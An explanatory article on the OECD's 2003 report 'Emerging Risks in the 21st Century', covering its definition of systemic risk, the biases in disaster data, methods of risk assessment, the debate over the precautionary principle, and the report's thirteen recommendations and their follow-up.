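# The OECD report "Emerging Risks in the 21st Century: An Agenda for Action" (2003)

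## What the report is, what it counts as a systemic risk, and why it expected more of them

*Emerging Risks in the 21st Century: An Agenda for Action* (2003) is a book-length OECD study of disasters that can damage the systems a society runs on, such as hospitals, power grids, water supply and telecommunications. It was the first OECD study of risk to cut across sectors in this way, and it ends with thirteen recommendations to governments and companies. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body in Paris. It had 30 member countries at the time, most of them rich, and its 1960 founding convention commits it to promoting growth, employment and trade.

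### How the OECD made it

The report came from the International Futures Programme (IFP), a unit the OECD created in 1990 to study long-term trends, which reported directly to the Secretary-General. One of the IFP's forerunners was Interfutures, which *The future of the Western world* (Andersson, 2019) describes as a research committee the OECD set up in 1975 to find out how futures research could help the West deal with "interdependence", which then seemed new. Interdependence is also the unifying theme of the 2003 report.

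Pierre-Alain Schieb initiated and coordinated the project, Barrie Stevens directed the preparation of the report and wrote parts of it, and Reza Lahidji was its principal author. They designed the study in 1999/2000 and finished it at the end of 2002, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 came in the middle of their work. A steering group oversaw them. Its members came from 19 government departments and agencies, seven companies and three international organisations, including the insurer Zurich, the bank ING, the tobacco company Philip Morris, the World Health Organization and the European Space Agency. According to the preface, the main findings and recommendations reflect a broad consensus in this group. The OECD published the report on the responsibility of its Secretary-General, so it does not state the agreed policy of the member countries.

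In September 2003 the IFP followed the report with a booklet for general readers that had almost the same title, the OECD's *Emerging risks in the 21st Century* (2003).

### What counts as an emerging systemic risk

The book's cover reads "Emerging Risks", while the title page reads "Emerging Systemic Risks". The word "Systemic" limits the report's subject.

The OECD defines risk as the combination of a hazard's probability and the damage it would do. A hazard is a potentially harmful event that may or may not occur. Developments whose timing, place and scale people can predict reasonably well do not count, so population ageing and climate change are classed as trends that alter hazards. Vulnerability describes the potential damage, meaning how much of a population, its property and its systems is exposed to a hazard and how badly they would suffer. For the same earthquake, vulnerability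 is high in a city of badly built housing and almost zero in an empty desert.

A risk is systemic when it affects vital systems, which are those a society needs to function, such as health care, transport, energy, food, water or communications. Car accidents do not count because, although they harm individuals, each crash has only an isolated effect on society.

This definition sorts risks by what they affect. The report also uses the idea of a system to draw attention to how an initial disturbance grows, spreads and interacts with other disturbances. Often both ideas apply, as when a storm brings down power lines and the blackout then stops the water pumps. But sometimes only one does. A fire that destroys a region's only hospital damages a vital system without any chain reaction, while a rumour can spread through a whole market and affect nothing vital.

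"Emerging" refers to the time horizon of the report, which covered changes over the next ten to fifteen years, and longer in some cases. An emerging risk can be new, like an accident with a new technology, or old and changing, like flooding. The report offered all these terms as working definitions that most experts could accept, since specialists in insurance, public health and nuclear safety used the same words differently.

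The report covers five clusters of risk: natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism. It leaves out threats to the functioning of markets, to macroeconomic stability (such as inflation or unsustainable public finances) and to political stability. It also excludes systemic risk in financial markets, the kind that materialised in the 2008 crisis, although it often discusses insurance. The boundary is not perfectly clear, because the report includes terrorism, and terrorists often aim to undermine political stability.

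For each cluster, the report follows what it calls the risk management cycle. Assessment comes first, then prevention, emergency management and recovery. The lessons of a disaster then feed back into the next assessment.

### The disaster record and its biases

The report's argument that such risks were growing starts from a count of disasters in EM-DAT, a database that the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) keeps in Belgium. EM-DAT includes an event if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads the authorities to declare a state of emergency or ask for international help.

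The OECD reported that natural disasters in the 1990s killed about 79,000 people a year and affected 200 million. Technological disasters such as explosions, fires and transport accidents killed about 8,000 a year. By some estimates, the yearly cost of disasters had risen from USD 2 billion in the 1960s to USD 70 billion in the 1990s. But deaths were mostly lower than in the first part of the century, which the OECD attributed to better health care, construction and emergency services.

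The apparent size of a disaster depends heavily on how it is measured. Hurricane Andrew struck the United States and the Bahamas in August 1992, killing 38 people and causing economic losses of nearly USD 30 billion. Sixteen months earlier, Cyclone Gorky had killed 138,000 people in Bangladesh but caused only modest insured losses. Rich countries bear most of the recorded economic losses, while most of the deaths occur in poor countries. Insurance data leave out much of this harm. Floods cause half of all deaths from natural catastrophes and a third of the economic losses, but only about a tenth of the insured losses, because in many parts of the world hardly anyone can buy flood insurance.

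According to Chapter 1, infectious diseases kill around 13 million people a year, roughly 150 times as many as natural and technological disasters combined. The book's summary links polluted water to the deaths of about 15 million children under five every year. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, because polluted water kills children chiefly through infection, and the 13 million should already include those deaths.

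The report conceded that better observation explained part of the upward trend, and called the question of whether natural disasters were becoming more frequent "highly controversial". A few lines later, it nevertheless concluded that the impact of risks on society had been increasing. The OECD's booklet for general readers left out these caveats. It said the menace to all that people value "has never been greater" and referred readers to a graph of reported disasters.

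*Specific Biases*, a page of EM-DAT's documentation, now goes much further than that concession and attributes the dominant trend to technology and new institutions. The steep rise begins in the 1960s, when the United States set up an office for foreign disaster assistance. CRED followed in 1973 and EM-DAT in 1988, while satellites, personal computers and then the web made it easier to hear about distant events. The page strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 from trend analyses. The OECD's charts run from 1950 to the 1990s, so this recommendation would exclude all their data.

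Some of this was already clear at the time. Guha-Sapir, Hargitt and Hoyois (2004), in *Thirty Years of Natural Disasters 1974-2003*, headed their chapter on the data "handle with care". According to Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* (2024), CRED's staff compiled the early part of the list in retrospect, when the available records were mainly of major events. After active registration began, the list included more and more small disasters. When the events are sorted by death toll, the number of small ones rises sharply in the 1980s and 1990s. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues (2025), in *EM-DAT*, likewise cite recent studies that attribute the rise up to the 2000s largely to better reporting of events with few deaths. The yearly number levels off after 2000, as *Geo-Disasters* (2025) also notes. A flat global count does not rule out an increase in particular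 hazards or places, and it does not measure how intense the events are.

The OECD drew the cost curve in current dollars, with no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates, so it would have risen even if the physical damage had stayed the same. The data are also sparse, since Delforge and colleagues find a figure for economic damage in only about 20% of the database's entries. The OECD team thought relative figures more informative. The Polish floods of July 1997, for example, cost close to USD 3 billion, which is middling for a disaster but was 3% of Poland's gross domestic product.

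More recent averages, from EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), allow a rough comparison.

| Source | Period | Deaths a year | People affected a year | Damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 1990s | 79,000 | 200 million | USD 70 billion |
| Guha-Sapir and colleagues | 1994–2003 | 58,000 | 255 million | USD 67 billion |
| EM-DAT | 2005–2024 | 57,429 | 169 million | USD 215 billion |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because the OECD's natural disasters include some famines, its cost figure covers disasters in general, and the latest series leaves out biological hazards. Single events also move the averages a lot. Gorky alone adds almost 14,000 deaths a year to any ten-year average that includes 1991, which accounts for much of the drop between the top two rows. Damage, not adjusted for inflation, has roughly tripled. The record therefore gives fair support to the claim that disasters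 cost more than they used to, but very little to the claim that they happen more often or kill more people.

### Four driving forces

The OECD expected more systemic risk chiefly because of four driving forces, which are long-term trends that change hazards, vulnerability or a society's ability to cope. Its forecast therefore did not depend on the count.

Demographic change raises risk mainly by making populations more vulnerable. The United Nations projected that the world's population would grow from about 6 billion to 9.3 billion by 2050, with virtually all the growth in developing countries and most of it in cities. A megacity exposes more people and property to any single event, and 40 of the 50 fastest-growing cities already lay in earthquake zones. The OECD expected the share of people over 60 in developed countries to rise from 19% in 2000 to 33% in 2050, and an influenza pandemic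 does more harm in an older population. Migration, which involved some 50 million people in 1996, exposes migrants to infection and leaves health systems dealing with diseases they cannot easily trace.

The environmental argument relies on the fact that a small shift in an average can greatly raise the odds of extremes. Suppose that yearly rainfall follows a bell curve and that a flood occurs when rainfall exceeds the mean by two standard deviations, which happens in about 2.3% of years. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation and the spread stays the same, the threshold is only one and a half deviations above the new mean, and the chance of a flood rises to 6.7%, almost three times as high. The same shift raises the odds of rarer extremes by a larger factor, nearly fivefold for a threshold at three deviations. The planet had warmed by 0.6 °C in the twentieth century, and the projections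 that the OECD cited for the twenty-first ranged from 1.4 to 5.8 °C. The report's evidence was weaker than its logic, because it cited an increase of 10 to 40% in total precipitation over northern Europe, which is a change in an average and does not show that extremes had become more frequent.

Technology has made the world more connected, which helps rescuers reach victims but also gives diseases, failures and attacks more ways to spread. A ship carrying contaminated water from Asia started the cholera epidemic that killed about 11,000 people in Latin America in the early 1990s. Forecasters expected international tourist arrivals to grow from 563 million in 1995 to 1.6 billion in 2020. The OECD also worried about technologies that alter living matter. Some replicate themselves, so a mistake could spread by itself and prove impossible to reverse, and some might be cheap to obtain once developed.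 The team cited a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy for the strongest version of this fear, that such technologies may be virtually impossible to control, but labelled the analysis controversial.

Concentration is the clearest of several parts of the socio-economic force. The OECD observed that, for the same safety level and total capacity, an accident does more damage with one supertanker than with several smaller ships. Suppose ten tankers each have a 1% chance of sinking in a given year, and one ship ten times the size has the same chance. The expected yearly spill is identical, but the large ship loses all ten loads at once in one year out of a hundred, while ten independent sinkings in the same year practically never happen. Concentration therefore leaves the average damage unchanged but shifts it into rare, very large events that overwhelm rescue services and insurers. The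 same holds for computer networks that all run the same software. Safety would have to improve as units grow, but the team feared that competition would push companies to reduce it.

The remaining strands concern society's capacity to respond. Governments were privatising and deregulating before anyone had settled who would be responsible for safety. Poverty persisted. Some 160 million children were malnourished in 1997, and malnutrition is an underlying cause of most child deaths from infectious disease. The mass media, which shape public views of risk more than experts do, were moving from information towards entertainment.

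These forces can offset or reinforce one another. In the OECD's example, people move to places without proper housing or sanitation and strain the local environment, which makes the next disaster worse. That disaster then wrecks basic services and drives more people to move. The report saw a chain of this type behind the floods that killed 30,000 people in Venezuela in December 1999.

The OECD cautioned that none of this made a rise in risk inevitable, writing that there is "no deterministic trend". People and companies adapt, insurers devise new instruments, technology offers cleaner energy and better vaccines, and governments can regulate. But the OECD worried about how long these responses would take to work. Even on the most favourable assumptions then available, warming would probably continue until the end of the century.

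### Five critical issues

From the four forces the OECD derived five issues that it expected to trouble every stage of risk management.

Migration, trade and connected technology increase mobility and complexity. The OECD described complexity as the number of potential interactions that might affect whether a hazard occurs and what its consequences are. That number grows faster than the system does. Twenty components form 190 pairs and forty form 780, so doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs. The OECD drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that many accidents happen when two or more failures coincide that designers had foreseen only separately. After the storms of 1999, France took much longer to restore electricity because its transport networks had also broken down.

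Megacities, company mergers and the replacement of varied crops by a few high-yield ones all increase scale and concentration. They concentrate risks that diversity would spread over space and time. The OECD proposed promoting diversity and building in redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over when a main component fails. Both make a system more resilient, meaning better able to keep working or recover quickly when damaged. The team also asked whether insurers could bear more frequent losses of USD 100 billion, or whether states would have to step in.

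Climate, drug resistance and new technology together produce the issue of changing conditions and uncertainty. A flood planner who relies on the last hundred years of river levels is likely to misjudge the risk if the climate has changed. There was hardly any record to consult on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people.

Responsibilities were shifting because the state's role was shrinking. When private operators and regulators replaced public monopolies, duties often remained undefined, and the OECD blamed this for failures in health services, food safety and transport. Courts pursued the individual operator or official in charge, which can leave the organisational causes of an accident in place and lead to another. The OECD judged that coordination between countries was "at best in its infancy".

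The last issue is the perception of risk. Public reaction can do more damage than the hazard itself. Researchers call this the social amplification of risk, in which news coverage, distrust and official missteps enlarge the consequences of an event. The OECD's main example was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in Europe in the late 1990s, where a large share of the total cost came from society's response to the perceived danger. Such responses are not simply irrational, according to the report, because experiments had shown that people care about more than probabilities and losses. They mind a risk less if they chose it or can control it, and more if someone else profits from it.

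## Assessing a risk and deciding what to do when knowledge is incomplete

### Measuring and estimating a risk

The usual measure of a risk is its expected loss, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. This single figure lets officials compare different kinds of risk, such as those posed by a chemical plant and a river. But a 1% chance of losing USD 10 billion and a 50% chance of losing USD 200 million have the same expected loss, USD 100 million, even though an insurer might pay for the smaller loss out of ordinary income and could be ruined by the larger one. The OECD noted that assessors therefore increasingly look at the whole range of possible losses, often by plotting the frequency of events against the damage they do. When caution matters most, they may use a deliberately high estimate instead of the average.

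The method for estimating probability and damage depends on the hazard. For floods, hydrologists start from records of river flow and give the strongest flow in a century a 1% chance of recurring in any later year. Old flood channels and archived descriptions show roughly where the water would go. For more detail, engineers adjust a computer model until it reproduces past floods, then run it with larger flows to map the land that would flood. These models work poorly for city streets and for mountain torrents that carry sediment. The OECD also worried that planners would apply the maps mechanically because the models look scientific.

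Toxicologists work from a dose-response relationship, which describes how harm changes with the dose. Regulators take a dose that had no observed effect in animal tests and divide it by a safety factor. Some US food rules calculate this factor by multiplying an allowance for differences between animals and people by another for differences among people. If each is ten, a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight that leaves rats unharmed becomes a permitted daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. For most carcinogens, assessors make the stricter assumption that no dose is entirely safe and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. They must also estimate how much of the substance people take in, and by what route.

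A single accident in an aircraft or nuclear reactor is too damaging for engineers to learn by trial and error, so they list the ways each part can fail. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a power cut also disables both once in 1,000 times, joint failure is about eleven times as likely. The risk of joint failure then comes almost entirely from the shared cause, which is the easiest thing to overlook. According to the OECD, engineers in the nuclear industry use such calculations to find a plant's weakest points and do not treat the total as a final judgement of its safety.

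The OECD concluded that no single figure is the "real" cost of a disaster, so analysts have to state whose costs they are counting. The cost of rehousing people, for example, is a loss to whoever compensates them but income for hotels. Studies of nuclear accidents usually count emergency measures and effects on physical and mental health, and leave out long-term political, economic and environmental damage.

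Dose-response relationships are unreliable for many microbes, because they mutate and their effects depend on conditions such as how consumers store and cook the food. Many producers therefore use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a system for following hazards along the whole food chain that was first developed to keep food safe in space. A dairy, for example, lists the hazards in its milk, including bacteria, and identifies the stages at which it must control them. One stage is pasteurisation, for which the dairy sets a minimum temperature and heating time. Instruments monitor both, and if the temperature drops, the dairy holds the milk back and heats it again. It also keeps records and runs extra tests, and an independent body checks that the system works. The Codex Alimentarius, an international food-standards commission with 167 member countries at the time, recommended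 HACCP, and most OECD countries had adopted it. The system depends on good basic hygiene and sets control points only for hazards that someone has identified.

### Where the methods fall short

The OECD found four weaknesses that recur across these fields. Assessors rely on past records, assume simple chains of cause and effect, neglect indirect damage, and oversimplify human behaviour.

Flood statistics show why past records can mislead. *What Are Flood Maps?*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, defines the "100-year flood" as one with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The risk over 30 years is higher than the name suggests. The chance of escaping such a flood for that long is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives homeowners the same figure for a 30-year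 mortgage. If a changing climate or new building upstream has raised the yearly chance to 2%, the 30-year figure becomes 45%. Recent experience may not reveal the change, because a town would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a flood.

This arithmetic treats each year as independent. The OECD cited experts who expected extreme events to cluster, because movements in the oceans and atmosphere can influence the weather for several years, but insurance schemes assumed that they did not. The report described how rivers in central Europe exceeded the levels expected once in a thousand years in July 1997, causing floods that killed over 100 people. Six months later, an ice storm dropped 100 millimetres of freezing rain on Quebec, where the once-a-century estimate was 15 millimetres. The OECD accepted that nobody could attribute either event individually to climate change. The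 original estimates may equally have been poor, since a century of data is little evidence of how large a thousand-year flood would be.

A small error in measuring a hazard can also lead to a large error in predicting the damage. By one estimate in the report, a 10% increase in the speed of a 200 km/h wind can increase the damage by 150%.

Official practice has been slow to change. Atlas 14, the US rainfall atlas that engineers use to design drains, still assumes that extreme rainfall does not change significantly over time. Its publisher, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, is replacing it with an atlas that accounts for trends in past observations and uses climate models to project rainfall up to 2100. NOAA planned to publish the new atlas in 2026 for the 48 contiguous states and in 2027 for other areas, more than twenty years after the OECD's warning.

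Risk assessments, especially those for health, often assume overly simple chains of cause and effect. Assessors tend to study one substance from one source, then add up the results as if the substances did not interact. But some pesticides and heavy metals accumulate in the environment for years and reach people by unexpected routes. Endocrine disrupters, chemicals that interfere with hormones, may act differently in mixtures and may not follow the usual relationship between dose and harm.

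Perrow's theory of accidents explains why engineered systems have a similar problem. In a complex system, parts do several jobs, stand close together or depend on the same surroundings, so a failure in one can spread to another through a connection nobody has identified. Checking every possible connection would take too many resources. Often the link becomes visible only after both parts have failed, when operators may misread the signals and take a "corrective" step that makes matters worse. Perrow concluded that such accidents are inherent in the system. The OECD's summary leaves out tight coupling, which the original theory also stresses. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene.

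If Perrow is right, a fault tree is least reliable for the accidents that matter most, because it contains only the combinations of failures its makers thought of. The OECD nevertheless recommended the engineers' approach as a model for other major risks. That approach is defensible for finding weak points, but much harder to defend for stating how likely a disaster is.

Indirect effects can exceed the direct damage, as happened with mad cow disease. The report's most detailed example is the magnitude 7.6 earthquake that struck Chi-Chi, Taiwan, on 21 September 1999. It stopped production at nearby memory-chip factories for only two weeks, but computer makers around the world depended on those chips. Wholesalers, unsure how bad the damage was, began to hoard them, and the spot price rose to four or five times its earlier level. The earthquake also brought down a transmission tower and disabled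 a switching station, which cut power to the science park at Hsinchu, 110 km from Chi-Chi. The park closed for several days, costing up to USD 100 million a day. An assessment that covered only damage to buildings would have missed both the hoarding and the blackout. The OECD still regarded the event as a near miss, because an earthquake centred on Hsinchu could have disrupted supplies for months.

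Studies of the ports hit by the 1964 Alaska and 1995 Kobe earthquakes found that indirect losses can be permanent, because a region that rebuilds slowly can lose business for good when competitors elsewhere take over the traffic. Other indirect losses are hard to see because nobody pays for what is at risk, such as the flood protection that wetlands provide. One estimate put the protection from the La Bassée wetlands in France at the equivalent of FFr 2 billion of infrastructure (about EUR 300 million).

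Most models either leave out people's decisions or assume that everyone behaves in a standard way, yet even in nuclear plants workers frequently modify their written instructions. Accident analyses in complex industrial settings attributed some 80% of cases to "human error", usually by a pilot, driver or other operator. The OECD distrusted this figure, citing a review of incident reporting in aviation which found that investigators gave organisational causes low priority because they are difficult to prove, cause arguments and rarely lead to changes. The 80% figure may therefore partly reflect which causes investigators chose to pursue.

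Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher who wrote a paper for the project, reviewed studies of large accidents, including the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and Chernobyl. These studies indicated that such accidents often do not result from a chance combination of technical failure and human error. This does not fit easily with Perrow's argument, which centres on unexpected combinations. The difference matters in practice because better management can prevent an accident if an organisation is gradually wearing down its own safeguards, whereas Perrow's argument points towards simpler systems. The OECD used both ideas without choosing between them.

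The report's remedies mostly combined methods and disciplines. The US National Weather Service predicted the Red River flood of April 1997 three months ahead by linking seasonal climate forecasts to models of rainfall and runoff, although it remained quite unsure how high the water would rise. Analysts can also run a model thousands of times with different plausible inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to see how much their uncertainty affects the result. This helps when they know which inputs matter, but it cannot reveal a cause that the model lacks.

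### Terrorism

Terrorism combines several of these weaknesses, and terrorists also adapt. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist group may switch targets when it meets better security. The risk at one site therefore depends on the protection at others, and assessors have to revise their estimates whenever defenders or terrorists change their behaviour. Assuming that safeguards fail independently is also less safe, since an attacker can try to defeat two at once. The OECD noted that safety assessments considered some of the same events as accidents but very seldom as deliberate acts.

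History is also a poor guide. According to research the report cited, the number of transnational attacks fell by almost 60% between the 1980s and the 1990s, while the number of people they killed or injured rose by 20%. The average attack therefore harmed about three times as many people, and anyone who counted only attacks would have thought the danger was decreasing.

After the September 2001 attacks, modellers began to combine expert opinion with game theory, the mathematics of decisions where each side anticipates the other. They estimated how likely a group was to choose a target and succeed, then simulated the losses. The OECD thought that insurers and people planning protection needed such tools, but regarded understanding the threat as "first and foremost an intelligence issue". That seems right, because a precise loss model adds little if its probabilities are guesses.

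### What cost-benefit analysis can settle

After assessors describe a risk, someone must decide whether to reduce it and by how much. Removing it entirely is seldom worth the cost, because the last reductions are usually the most expensive and achieve the least. One common shortcut is to accept any risk smaller than those people already accept. The OECD objected that this ignores what people gain from each risk and how easily they could avoid it. For example, an activity with no benefits and a cheap substitute may cause as many deaths as one with large benefits.

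Cost-benefit analysis is meant to include all of this. The analyst lists the possible futures under each option, assigns each future a probability, and puts a monetary value on every cost and benefit. The analyst then applies a discount rate, which gives later years less weight, and recommends the option with the highest expected total. The choice of rate can change which option is recommended. At 3% a year, USD 1 billion of damage a century from now counts as USD 52 million today, while at zero it counts in full. The OECD reported a growing consensus on using lower rates, possibly zero, for distant effects on things that have no market price.

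The value of a life is another contested input. One method adds up a person's future earnings, which gives people outside the workforce a value of zero. Another uses what people say they would pay to avoid a danger, or what their choices imply they would pay. But this raises the question of why anyone should have to pay for a normal degree of safety. Standard calculations also add up costs and benefits regardless of who bears the costs and who receives the benefits.

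Safety programmes differ by several orders of magnitude in the value they implicitly place on saving a life. Supporters of a purely scientific approach consider this wasteful. If one programme spends USD 100 million per life saved and another spends USD 1 million, moving USD 100 million from the first to the second would save 99 more lives overall. Social scientists reply that the differences may reflect things people value, such as control over a risk. The OECD accepted part of each argument. It held that people's values belong in the decision, but that the public has limited information and it is debatable whether dread should always guide collective choices.

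Uncertainty weakens the method more when it concerns how a system works than when it concerns a number. If a yearly probability is known only to lie between 1% and 3%, for example, the analyst can repeat the calculation across the range. For xenotransplantation, an analyst would have to know how microbes in an animal organ behave and mutate inside a human body, and nobody knew that. Calculations for nuclear waste sites could require assuming that policy stays stable for the next 10,000 years. The OECD still wanted officials to examine costs and benefits in such cases, including those of speculative extreme scenarios, but did not think the result could settle the decision.

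### Learning first or acting first

The OECD distinguished two strategies for cases where an assessment is too uncertain to guide a decision. Under "learn then act", authorities take no preventive action at first and refine their assessment as they gain experience. Under "act then learn", they begin with restrictions based on how bad the harm might be, then relax or tighten them as research progresses.

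The OECD's example of learning first is radiation protection. Before the Second World War, the tolerated dose in the United States was 25 rem a year (a chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem). In 1948 the national radiation-protection body cut the limit to 15 rem, and in 1959 its international counterpart proposed 5 rem for workers and 0.5 rem for the public. The drawback of this approach was the cancers that the earlier limits allowed. But the example fits less well than the OECD suggested, because the national body was already acting before the evidence was complete. Its 1948 cut followed a hypothesis that long exposure to low doses might be harmful, and it also recommended keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

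In 1974 scientists voluntarily suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, because they feared effects on health and the environment. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, they classified experiments by their speculative risks and matched each class to a level of containment. National health authorities turned this work into strict guidelines, then loosened them for one class after another. According to the OECD, scientists everywhere observed the moratoria. The OECD praised Asilomar for building public trust, but acknowledged that people still disagreed about whether knowledge had advanced enough to justify each relaxation. Asilomar may be hard to copy because the people who agreed to stop the experiments were the ones who could do them.

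If society acts first, it gives up benefits while it waits for evidence, and sometimes it also spends money developing an alternative. The drawback of learning first is that harm may become harder to prevent over time. Suppose that suspending a product would cost USD 50 million, and that there is a 5% chance the product is dangerous. If the damage would be irreversible and reach USD 2 billion, the expected cost of waiting for proof is USD 100 million, so suspension is cheaper. If monitoring would limit the damage to USD 200 million, the expected cost of waiting is only USD 10 million. In practice nobody may be able to justify the 5% estimate, and the debate is then largely about whether a mistake could still be corrected after waiting.

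### The dispute over precaution

The precautionary principle puts the case for acting before the evidence is complete into legal form. The OECD traced it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "forecaring principle", of the 1970s. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The OECD misquoted this as "serious and irreversible", which would set a much higher bar because a threat would have to meet both conditions.

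Supporters of the precautionary principle argue that some harm will be irreversible by the time scientists can prove it, so requiring proof before acting means treating a possible hazard as safe until it is too late. Critics fear that governments can use an unproven danger as an excuse to block imports or avoid a proper assessment. By 2003, the World Trade Organization had dealt with one such dispute, over hormones in beef, and the European Court of Justice had ruled against France's ban on British beef in December 2001.

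The OECD accepted the precautionary principle but warned against using it as a substitute for science or as an excuse to escape trade agreements. It drew on the European Commission's guidance of February 2000, which required precautionary measures to be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent, open to revision and based on an analysis of costs and benefits. These conditions make protectionism harder to disguise, but they do not define how much evidence of danger is enough, the main point on which the two sides disagree. The OECD thought an international understanding "seems within reach", but acknowledged that substantial differences remained.

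The underlying argument continues in US radiation policy. The rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits, is based on the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. But Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few tenths of a rem it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping ALARA and keeping the workers' limit at 5 rem a year, the figure proposed in 1959. The international recommendation is now an average of 2 rem a year.

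The commission's chairman said the change would remove ambiguity, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that ALARA already allows trade-offs. Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, saw both sides. Protective equipment worn against a low dose can cause heat stress that does more harm than the radiation. But Higley worried about keeping the 5-rem limit, because average doses had stayed well below it under ALARA. The commission was still preparing the change in late August 2026, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*.

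### Decision analysis and public deliberation

The OECD also recommended decision analysis, a set of techniques for breaking a difficult choice into its options, consequences, probabilities and values. It is based on the view that no level of risk is acceptable everywhere, because what people should accept depends on the alternatives. A risk that is tolerable today may stop being so when a safer option appears. The method can also identify non-technical solutions. For example, if residents oppose a factory because they distrust its managers, a local committee with the power to veto decisions may achieve more than a further cut in emissions. Where experts disagree about whether to count deaths or years of life lost, the people affected can help choose the measure.

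The report based its approach to involving affected citizens on a 1996 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which combined analysis with deliberation. Experts use analysis to answer factual questions. Officials, experts and affected citizens deliberate about which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and their discussion may lead the experts to do more analysis. Citizens therefore help define the problem rather than only comment on a finished assessment. The OECD expected this to improve the analysis and give decisions more legitimacy, and thought it could warn officials early about economic or political trouble.

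The case for deliberation is plausible, but the chapter offers little evidence that it leads to better decisions. The OECD's booklet for general readers said that deliberation could let well-organised private interests gain influence at the expense of the public. The report quoted the summary of an OECD conference on genetically modified food, which found apparent agreement that the process should be "open, transparent and inclusive", but "no consensus on how this should be done in practice".

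## The recommendations, what came of them, and how the report has been judged

The report's final chapter contains thirteen recommendations in five groups. Each group ends with a proposal for work the OECD could do itself.

| Group | One specific measure | Work proposed for the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Broader, more consistent risk policy (1–3) | Rank risks across sectors when allocating safety budgets | Voluntary reviews of how countries manage risk |
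| Public and private sectors (4–6) | Make insurance compulsory where a company's liability is limited | A study of how to pay for very large disasters |
| Informing and involving the public (7–8) | Give risk assessment to independent agencies | Better ways to inform and consult people |
| International co-operation (9–11) | Bring more space agencies into a charter on using satellites after disasters | A forum for emergency managers |
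| Technology and research (12–13) | Count the cost of a major failure when buying critical systems | A study of satellites in risk management and who would pay for them |

### What the OECD asked for

The report called for a more consistent policy because countries tended to manage each risk separately. Many countries worry little about radon, a radioactive gas that collects inside houses, and a great deal about nuclear accidents. Ranking the two would help show whether the difference reflects the risks themselves, gaps in knowledge, people's values or waste.

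The OECD also advised governments to prefer reversible decisions. That principle gives limited guidance, because in the OECD's own examples it can justify either acting first or learning more first.

The recommendations on the private sector are mainly about incentives. The OECD wanted whoever creates a risk to pay for the damage, and it wanted insurance to be compulsory as a rule where the law limits a company's liability. Suppose a company worth USD 50 million runs a plant with a 1% chance each year of causing USD 1 billion of damage. The expected damage is USD 10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is USD 500,000. A safety measure that halves the chance of an accident would save society USD 5 million a year but the company only USD 250,000. If the measure costs USD 2 million a year, the company has no financial reason to adopt it. With full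 compulsory insurance, priced according to the risk, the measure would cut the company's premium by about USD 5 million a year, which is more than it costs.

The OECD also encouraged self-regulation as a complement to official controls, arguing that accidents are expensive for operators in the long run. This fits poorly with its own warning that competition leads companies to cut safety spending because the benefits come later than the costs. Compulsory insurance deals with part of that problem, but only if insurers can estimate the risk well enough to set premiums.

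The case for independent risk assessment drew on the history of mad cow disease. According to a case study by Kerstin Dressel in the report, Britain's agriculture ministry had controlled almost all the infectious material since 1988. Researchers needed its permission to obtain samples and to publish, which largely shut out those who thought people could catch the disease. In March 1996 the British government announced that people probably had caught it. German officials had rejected a monitoring programme because they believed their country had no infected cattle. The share of German housewives who said they ate no beef rose from 13% just before the announcement to 32% by August.

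The OECD concluded that assessors should have no link to policy decisions, but in the same recommendation it called for deliberation with affected groups at every step, including the choice of questions. The chapter does not explain how to keep an assessment independent when the choice of question largely determines the answer.

The OECD's most concrete request on international co-operation was for more space agencies to join a charter under which members co-ordinate their satellites after a disaster. The European and French space agencies had signed it in June 2000, and several others had since joined. The OECD also suggested an early-warning system for asteroids and other near-Earth objects. For risks on which scientists cannot yet offer agreed advice, it proposed that a few willing countries start co-operating and others join later, as had happened with the conventions on nuclear liability.

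The technology proposals included applying military tools such as remote sensing to disaster work and using public purchasing to avoid dependence on a single type of hardware or software.

The satellite charter and the purchasing rule specify who should do what, as does the advice that governments set up independent bodies to investigate accidents. Most of the rest are more general. "Adopt a broader view on risk", for example, could apply to any ministry and would be easy to satisfy. None of the thirteen recommendations has a deadline, a budget or a measure of success. The OECD's five proposals for its own work are easier to trace.

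### The country reviews

The OECD acted on the first of those proposals within the year by launching the Futures Project on Risk Management Policies. The OECD's *Japan Floods* (2006) describes the project's focus by repeating the 2003 proposal almost word for word, including the phrase "the challenges, present and future". Reza Lahidji, the 2003 report's principal author, wrote *Japan Floods* with Marit Undseth.

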